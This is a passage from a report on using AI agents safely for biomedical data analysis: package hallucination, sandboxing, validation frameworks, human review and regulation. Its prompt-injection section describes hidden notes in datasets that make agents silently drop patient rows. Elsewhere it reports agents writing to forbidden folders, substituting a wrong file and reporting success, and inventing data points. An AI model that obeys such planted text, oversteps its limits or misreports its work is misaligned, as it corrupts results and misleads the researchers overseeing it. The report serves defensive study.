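Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was in the same range as the commercial ones. Rates were higher for Python, the more relevant language here, where 4% to 6% of all responses contained at least one invented name.

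Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as wrong when a Python package's installation name differed from its name in scripts. Biopython, for example, appears in scripts as "Bio".

Attackers have exploited few invented package names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in only one. He did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so asking a second model whether a package is real provides little protection.

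Small models that a hospital could run on modest hardware may do worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because earlier studies had found that small models invent package names more often than large ones. Giving the models information from the package registry lowered the rate of invented names in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. Churilov did not test small local models, or agents that can look names up.

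Spracklen and colleagues point out that confirming a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may already have registered the name. A pinned list is safer. Someone reviews each package and records its exact version and a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The sandbox then installs only from the hospital's own copies, so an invented name fails to install. The review takes staff time whenever a project needs new software, and the list may lead the agent to use an approved but less suitable tool.

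### Instructions hidden in files and web pages

Agents read papers, web pages, dataset descriptions and comments in code. Any of these can contain text that tells the model to do something its user did not request, which is called indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the document.

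*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines real manuscripts containing concealed instructions meant to influence reviewers who use AI. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that research agents are especially exposed to such instructions because they routinely read outside documents. In one hypothetical example, a note in a dataset's description makes the agent silently leave out inconvenient rows. At the hospital, a similar note could make the agent drop patients from the analysis without violating any sandbox restriction.

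Tests show that many models are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but because the attacks were deliberate, they don't show how often an ordinary user would meet one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants achieved more than 8,000 successful attacks across 13 models and 41 scenarios. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that an undefended open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-14B, followed instructions planted in tool results in all 144 trials, and that several of the defences tested made agents more likely to follow such instructions. Qwen-2.5-14B is an older model, but a hospital could realistically run a model of its size on its own server.

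Blocking all hidden text would also block directions that projects write for their own agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that such directions made up most text of this kind on GitHub. The study groups existing defences into software that detects suspicious text, special training for models, markers around outside material, and designs that keep outside material from controlling what the agent does.

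The hospital could use the last approach by giving one agent access to the web but not to patient data. That agent would fill in a short form with details such as the name and version of a recommended tool. A second agent would analyse the patients' sequences and receive only the completed form from the first, after a person had checked it. A bad recommendation could still get through, but the agent that reads hostile text would have no patient records to leak.

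False data can mislead an agent even when it contains no hidden instructions. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether Claude, Codex and Gemini agents would use falsified public datasets. With a minimal prompt, the agents retrieved the false data in 91% of runs. A more critical prompt reduced this to 77%, but much of the apparent resistance came from agents that never downloaded the data rather than agents that recognised it as false. Restricting downloads to approved sources helps only if someone has checked those sources.

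### Hosted or local models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so everything the model reads leaves the hospital, even when the code runs in-house. Charles University's container runs on the university's own cluster, but its guide warns that Biomni sends the task, uploaded files and intermediate results to the chosen model provider.

The owners of the data may restrict which AI tools can receive it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) reminds researchers that they may not share controlled-access data, or data derived from it, with public generative AI tools. An intermediate table could therefore be as restricted as the sequences it came from. NIH (2025) has proposed revising its genomic data policy, so researchers need to check the current text. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)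 applications and models* forbids feeding participant-level data, directly or indirectly, into publicly available generative models.

Both rules refer to public tools. A hospital may have a private contract under which the provider agrees not to keep the data or train on it. Each dataset's terms determine whether that is acceptable, and the hospital should ask before the first run.

A hospital can run a local model, which it downloads and runs on its own hardware. This keeps prompts and error messages inside the hospital, as long as network limits also stop the generated code from sending data out. Some secure environments forbid even local models. For example, UK LLC, which gives researchers access to linked data from long-running population studies, does not currently allow anyone to bring in pre-trained models or their weights.

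Local models may also be less capable, as in BioAgent Bench, where the open-weight model GLM-4.7 completed fewer steps than Claude Opus 4.5.

A hospital can also use a hosted model without showing it any patient data. The model writes the script from a list of column names and a few invented records, and staff run it on the real data inside the sandbox. If the script fails, they send back only the error type and line number. The model then has less information for repairs, so staff will have to fix some crashes themselves.

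Whichever model the hospital uses, it also needs to control what leaves the sandbox. UK Biobank (2026) describes three cases, none involving an agent, in which it believes people exported participant-level data from its research platform before the data appeared for sale online. According to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*, UK Biobank suspended access while it introduced daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files. A size limit would stop someone from taking 60 genomes, but not a table of 60 diagnoses, because that file is so small.

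The execution trace needs the same protection, because it may contain rows of patient data that a script printed. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to check their old code repositories for participant data, and its penalties include permanent bans. The hospital should keep the full trace in the protected environment and publish a version without patient data.

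### RADAgent, a local design

*RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps both the data and the model on one server. The agent analyses RADseq data, which cover only selected parts of each genome, making it cheaper to compare many individuals. Its open-weight model has 30 billion parameters, which take up 60 GB at two bytes each and fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor.

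RADAgent divides the analysis into 16 steps and gives the model only the tools for the current step, with a default limit of 200 tool calls. After each step, ordinary software checks the files on disk instead of relying on the model's report. If simpler repairs fail, a separate repair agent may apply one fix at a time. Its rules forbid it from changing the raw sequences, the reference genome, the project's metadata or anything outside the project folder.

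Guo and colleagues tested the system on 476 crayfish from 19 populations, about 101 GB of data. In 16 runs, the file check made 15 corrections where the model had reported a failure or used up its calls even though the output was valid. Each correction avoided an unnecessary retry or a halt.

The check was much weaker at finding bad output, catching 39 of the 87 faults (44.8%) that Guo and colleagues introduced across the 16 steps. Comparing files with stored reference results caught all 12 that had a valid structure but wrong numbers, though a new study has no such results. In another test, with the file check switched off, the agent received a corrupt file of genetic variants, substituted the wrong file and reported success.

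Guo and colleagues conclude that RADAgent reliably automates the workflow. The crayfish runs support this for undamaged data and a procedure experts had already defined. The fault tests show that a hospital could not rely on RADAgent to detect damaged data. The evaluation also did not include patients or a hosted model for comparison.

The repair agent's record also shows that written rules are not enough. In two of its nine uses, both early in development, it tried to write to folders its rules prohibited, including the one with the reference genome. Neither attempt touched the main dataset. If the operating system makes those folders read-only, such writes fail whether or not the model follows its instructions.

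## Review and validation before a result is used

A sandbox limits the damage that generated code can do, but someone still has to decide whether the code's result is good enough to use. In 2026, three research groups proposed ways to make that decision in bioinformatics. All three require more evidence than a finished run, but they differ in whether they assess a whole workflow, a single biological claim or the reusable software that an agent calls.

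### Three proposed frameworks

Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, describe each tested use of an agent under three headings. Function covers what the agent demonstrably did, such as planning, running tools or repairing code. Evidence covers the traceable sources behind its actions and claims, such as papers, databases and measurements. Validation records how far anyone has tested the result, in five stages:

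| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| V0 | The agent produced explanations or plans, without a demonstrated run |
| V1 | A tool or script ran successfully |
| V2 | Another person could replay the computation from the recorded inputs, settings, software and trace |
| V3 | Someone also evaluated the output with scientific checks that suit the task |
| V4 | A new experiment or prospective study also tested the agent's output |

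Each stage includes the ones before it, so an agent with a high benchmark score stays at V1 if nobody could replay its run. V4 applies only to the claim that the experiment tested. For example, confirming that a designed peptide folds as intended does not show that it binds to its target.

Pham and Hy classified 109 published systems. Most reached V3 and seven reached V4. Systems with more functions had not necessarily undergone more testing. Their classification shows that a reader can apply the scale to published work, but it does not show that V3 results are right more often than V1 results.

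Ang and colleagues propose five validation gates for assessing individual claims. The execution gate requires complete and valid output files, and the design gate requires data that can answer the question. The inference gate covers the statistics. At the biological gate, a reviewer looks at controls and contradictory evidence. At the external gate, the claim needs support from outside the original analysis, such as other patients or a laboratory experiment. Their separate reporting framework, THREAD-Bio, lists what researchers should record in ten domains, from the biological question and the data to the agent's decisions and the people who approved them.

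In one of Ang and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an agent reports a disease-specific immune-cell state. The code ran and the plots look plausible, but the patients' samples and the healthy samples were sequenced in different batches. The claim fails at the design gate because no analysis of those data can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the batch. The agent may still describe the cells it found, as long as it doesn't attribute them to the disease. They call this calibrated abstention, meaning that a failed gate limits what the report may claim but need not stop all work.

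Corpas and colleagues sort the reusable modules that agents call into three tiers. A research-grade module needs unit tests, tests with empty and malformed files, and a researcher who reviews every output. A benchmarked module also needs independently measured performance on public reference datasets, with confidence intervals and documented failures. A clinical-grade module also needs validation at several independent sites, locked software versions, a full audit trail and regulatory review. Corpas and colleagues place all four systems they examined, including AutoBA and ClawBio, in the research-grade tier.

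A system could be at V3 on one scale and only research grade on the other, because developers can reach V3 with their own scientific checks but the benchmarked tier requires checks by someone else. Anyone who reads that an agent is "validated" needs to know which scale the writer used and who did the checking.

None of the three groups has shown that its framework catches errors that ordinary review would miss. Ang and colleagues call THREAD-Bio a testable hypothesis and suggest having several researchers apply it to the same systems, then measuring how well they agree and how long it takes. Corpas and colleagues ran only one experiment, the test of ClawBio's drug-response module on three bad files and one valid one. Corpas created and maintains ClawBio, so an outside test would carry more weight.

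### A procedure in eight steps

The proposals overlap enough to suggest a provisional order of steps for checking a single result. The last column of the table separates measured evidence from accepted practice.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prespecified plan | An outcome, threshold or comparison chosen after seeing the results | Accepted practice, with mixed results in the eye-hospital study |
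| 2. Input checks | Empty files, the wrong genome version, misread codes or units | Measured, mostly on data from outside biomedicine |
| 3. Limits on repairs | A dropped sample or loosened filter that stops a crash | Proposed, with measured evidence for related controls |
| 4. Saved code, environment and trace | Undisclosed reruns and discarded results | Measured for model auditors, accepted practice for people |
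| 5. A person's reading of the decisive steps | An unsuitable method, or code that departs from the plan | Case studies, without a detection rate |
| 6. Independent rerun | Missing files, unrecorded edits and some coding mistakes | Accepted practice, with measured limits when the same agent repeats the work |
| 7. Sensitivity analysis | A conclusion that depends on one debatable setting | Accepted practice, with measured evidence that settings change results |
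| 8. New data or an experiment | A finding that holds only in the original data | Measured |

The plan should name the data, the main comparison, the method and the thresholds before anyone sees a result. Corpas and colleagues suggest writing it as an exact sequence of module calls with fixed settings and depositing it in a public registry. Software can then compare the registered sequence with what the agent ran and list every difference. This is harder when an agent writes new code, because two different scripts can do the same thing. Someone also has to make the comparison, because an agent may not follow the plan. Given a detailed plan, the agent at Moorfields included most of the eyes that had been missing from the analysis, but it still put the forbidden injection count into its model.

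Input checks come before the agent writes any code. Software can confirm the number of samples, the units and the genome version. A person who knows the study should confirm what the coded values mean, such as whether 1 stands for men or women. The best measured support for these checks comes from RADAR, which made far fewer silent errors when the agent received evidence about its data sources. A failed check should stop the run, because agents in BioAgent Bench often continued after noticing a damaged file.

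Ang and colleagues propose letting an agent make technical repairs, such as correcting a file path, without approval. It needs approval to change the samples, a quality filter, the reference genome, the statistical model or the main comparison. The approval record should state the decision, the reviewer, the evidence the reviewer saw, the conditions for approval and any later override. The harness has to enforce the limit, because warnings alone barely reduced wrong answers in the SilentGuard experiment. Nobody has run the same experiment on scientific repairs, but a harness could at least count the data records and compare the settings before and after each repair.

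The saved record should include the final script, the failed attempts, the raw log, package versions, random seeds, data versions and the name of the model. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to extend a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. They found that AI-written summaries of the agents' sessions shortened or obscured some of the decisions. The agents also overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so the researchers recommend having ordinary software save the log automatically.

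In step 5, a person reads the parts of the code that determine the result: those that select the records, define the outcome and specify the statistical formula, along with every repair that changed any of them. The person then compares the wording of the conclusion with the output.

An independent rerun can use the saved code or new code. A colleague who runs the saved code on a clean computer will find missing files and edits made by hand, but a wrong formula will give the same wrong answer again. A second analyst who writes new code from the plan might also catch the wrong formula. Asking the same agent to repeat its work is the weakest option because every run can share a mistake, as with the missing eyes at Moorfields.

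A sensitivity analysis changes settings that competent analysts might disagree about. Wijesooriya and colleagues showed, for example, that changing the background gene list alone can alter much of a gene-set result. The plan should list these settings in advance and the report should include every result, so that the analysis doesn't become another search for a significant one.

The last step is to test the claim on something the agent has not seen. One success may not be enough. For example, a Ginkgo recipe tuned on one protein worked less well for several others.

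Ang and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant checks when the data, reference, model, comparison or strength of the claim changes, but not after every routine command.

### A pathway, a dengue map and a PCR mix

In the invented gene-set example, an agent selected 100 genes, 5 of them from one pathway. The plan would name the background list, the version of the gene-set library and the correction for multiple tests. An input check would confirm which samples came from patients, and the harness would require approval before the agent dropped any genes whose names did not match. A reviewer most needs to check the line that passes the background list to the test, because the p-value is 0.0033 with a background of 20,000 genes but 0.0745 with the 8,000 that the experiment measured.

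Rerunning the script would repeat the analysis with whichever gene list it contains. For the sensitivity analysis, suppose a looser detection threshold keeps 10,000 genes, 190 of them in the pathway, and the agent selects the same 100 genes. The p-value is then about 0.042. With the same five genes, the p-value can therefore be above or below 0.05 depending on a threshold that nobody can fix exactly, even before correcting for the hundreds of other pathways tested. The researcher can report the pathway as a lead, and could then test it alone in a second group of patients, which avoids the need to correct for the others.

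The dengue map has 400 cases in one district and 200 in another, but 40 records in the first district and 100 in the second lack coordinates. Counting incomplete records before the analysis reveals these gaps. The plan should state whether the map shows counts or rates, and whether it places a case at the patient's home or at the place of infection. If the script crashes and the agent tries to delete the 140 incomplete records, the harness should stop it and ask a person.

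If the records still name the district, that person can restore the true counts. If they don't, a sensitivity analysis can give the limits of the ratio between the two districts. Assigning all 140 cases to the second district gives 360 and 240, a ratio of 1.5, and assigning them all to the first gives 500 and 100, a ratio of 5. The first district has more cases either way, so the uncertainty matters only for decisions that depend on the size of the gap. A rerun has to start from the original records, because the trimmed file would produce the same wrong map. Newly reported cases with complete addresses would provide the outside test.

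In the laboratory example, the script prepares a PCR mix with ten times too little primer. The plan would state the final primer concentration, 0.5 µM, and the signal expected from a sample known to contain the target DNA. The script should read the stock's concentration from the inventory. The agent may correct a tube's position, but it needs approval to change a concentration or the batch size. A reviewer can check the primer volume by calculating 0.5 µM × 500 µL / 10 µM, which gives 25 µL rather than the 2.5 µL in the script.

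Rerunning the script in a simulator would not help because the simulator does not model the reaction. Here, the last two steps of the procedure become one small pilot that uses known DNA and includes a few wells at half and double the intended concentration. A protocol has no value until it works at the bench, whereas a gene-set result can be a useful lead before anyone tests it on new data.

### Matching the checks to the use

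Corpas and colleagues argue that scrutiny should be proportional to the consequences of an error, and Pham and Hy make validation depend on the claim. The division below applies that principle to the eight steps. Its cut-offs are a judgement that no study has tested.

| Use | Minimum checks | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Steps 2 to 4, and a person's reading before anyone acts on the result | A lead for further work |
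| Publication | Steps 1 to 7, plus step 8 for causal or general claims | A finding with stated limits |
| Public-health decision | Steps 1 to 7 by someone outside the team, then monitoring as new data arrive | An action that officials can revise |
| Clinical decision | All eight steps, at several sites and with locked software | One specified use in patients |

Some false positives are acceptable in an exploratory analysis if a researcher catches them before building on them. The analysis may lack a fixed plan, but it needs a complete trace, including the versions the agent discarded.

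Public-health decisions often cannot wait, which makes it hard to decide how much validation to require first. Ang and colleagues suggest considering whether an action is reversible as well as how serious an error would be. For example, a health department could send a mosquito-control team to a district based on a provisional map and redirect the team the following week. The department should require more evidence before committing a season's budget.

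Corpas and colleagues accept almost no false negatives in clinical use, where a missed diagnosis can harm a patient before anyone notices the error. They also warn that an agent told to calculate a genetic risk score will tend to choose a model developed mainly in people of European ancestry, which may be miscalibrated for people of other ancestries. The validation sites therefore need to include the kinds of patients who will receive the test.

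### What human reviewers catch and miss

Human review appears in all three proposals, but the evidence for it comes from case studies with very different materials:

| Work under review | What the reviewers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-hospital analyses | Scripts, outputs and a reference analysis | They found missing eyes, a forbidden variable and an undisclosed rerun |
| Fusion simulations | Code, session logs and experimental data | They found a missing term and invented data points |
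| EpidemIQs manuscripts | Papers, scripts and output files | They gave lower scores than a model judge that saw only the text |
| Papers at a machine-learning conference | Mainly the papers | They missed more than 100 invented citations |

In the fusion project, Bhave and colleagues asked an agent to reproduce a published model of tritium leaving an irradiated ceramic. The agent left out a term for the tritium released when heat repairs defects in the material, so the model overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. The original paper was ambiguous on this point, and the agent carried the ambiguity into the code. Human review and extensive testing exposed the omission, which the automated checks alone had missed. A reviewer who only compared the code with the paper might also have missed it.

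In a second case, an agent had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some, made up others and expressed no doubt about the result. The researchers eventually did the work by hand. The same could happen when an agent extracts numbers from biomedical papers, and invented points can be hard to notice because they can follow a plausible curve.

The conference figure comes from an analysis that Bhave and colleagues cite. It found the invented citations in 53 accepted papers, and the authors and several reviewers had overlooked each one. Fluent text may have made the references look trustworthy. The reviewers' miss rate cannot be calculated from this count because it excludes the invented citations they caught.

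People can also make poor use of correct output. Corpas and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors using conventional resources (p = 0.60). The model alone scored substantially higher than the doctors, so adding a person doesn't guarantee that the better judgement is used.

In the successful reviews at Moorfields and in the fusion project, the reviewers could open the code and compare its results with a reference or an experiment. Neither study gave a second group of reviewers only the final report, so neither measured how much the code and trace helped. The Carnegie Mellon test made that comparison and found a large benefit, but its reviewer was a language model.

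### Does review cancel the time saved?

Agents can produce analyses faster than people can check them. If an agent takes one hour per analysis and a reviewer takes six, then in a 40-hour week the agent can produce 40 analyses and the reviewer can check six or seven. The rest would either wait or go out unchecked. Agents also add to the reviewer's work by writing more code than the task needs. Bhave and colleagues saw this in both of their cases, and the agents simplified their code only when a developer told them to.

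A rough comparison from the same project suggests that using an agent can still save time after review is included. A developer with an agent took about six hours on a task similar to one that had previously taken an experienced contributor four to five days, a saving of 26 to 34 hours if a day is eight hours. Code written by a person also needs independent review, so only the additional time spent reviewing the agent's code reduces the saving. Bhave and colleagues caution that the comparison was not controlled, and the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

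A reviewer does not need to read every part of an agent's trace with equal care. Suppose a trace contains 60 repairs and each takes five minutes to check, so that checking them all would take five hours. If 12 of them changed data, settings or methods and the other 48 were technical, the reviewer could check the 12 in an hour.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on somebody sorting the repairs correctly. The few lines of Python that skipped damaged patient files would look like routine error handling. A reviewer could also check a random 8 of the 48 technical repairs, which would add 40 minutes. If six of the 48 had changed the science without anyone noticing, the chance of catching at least one in the sample would be 69%. If only one had, it would be 17%. Random checks can reveal that the sorting is unreliable, but they are likely to miss a single bad repair. Automatically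 counting records before and after each repair would help more with that problem.

For most research, it is better for reviewers to concentrate on consequential decisions, provided the harness keeps the full trace in case someone later has doubts. In clinical use, a missed error can do enough harm to justify reading everything. Ang and colleagues also want teams to measure the review itself, including how long it takes, how often reviewers disagree and which errors they find. A team could then drop an approval step where reviewers never find a problem.

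### Binding rules and advice

Much of the official guidance on AI-produced evidence is advice, although older rules still bind the people who use these tools.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) as a draft. In June 2026, the agency's website still labelled it "Not for implementation" and described its recommendations as non-binding. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025), the draft sets out seven steps for judging whether a model's output is credible. The amount of evidence needed depends on the context of use, meaning the particular job the output does, and on the risk the model poses in that job.

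The FDA's draft guidance on artificial intelligence applies when AI produces information to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An agent's gene-set analysis that helps a company choose a target would therefore fall outside it. If the company later submitted an agent's analysis of trial data as evidence that the drug works, the draft would probably apply.

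The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles in January 2026. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* includes a clear context of use, documented data, a risk-based assessment of performance, and management throughout the system's life. The principles cover more stages than the draft, from early research to monitoring after a drug is on sale. Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) notes that adoption is voluntary, though the principles may shape later rules.

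Manufacturers that use AI are still responsible for meeting existing quality requirements. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When inspectors found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives reportedly said that the AI had not told them about the requirement. The case concerned documents, not analysis code, but the FDA is unlikely to accept the same excuse from a company that submits an agent's analysis.

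Clinical laboratories in the United States must also comply with federal certification rules. Corpas and colleagues note that if an agent chooses the software for finding variants in a patient's genome, the laboratory must still be able to lock the version, validate the configuration and keep an adequate audit trail. This would be very hard if the agent chose a different method for each patient. Corpas and colleagues propose a replay mode that repeats the logged decisions exactly, without having the language model choose again.

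Funders and data providers can require researchers to follow rules as a condition of receiving funding or data. NIH restricts the sharing of controlled-access genomic data with public AI tools, and UK Biobank has a similar rule. Following these rules protects participants' privacy but does not show whether an analysis is correct.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has recommended since 2023 that authors disclose their use of AI tools and that journals not accept a chatbot as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The recommendation binds authors when a journal adopts it. Reviewers learn from the disclosure that an agent took part, but they still need the code and trace to check what it did.

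The FDA's position on AI may change. Bilodeau (2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. The FDA (2026) has since said that a regulatory framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" under an executive order, is a key priority.
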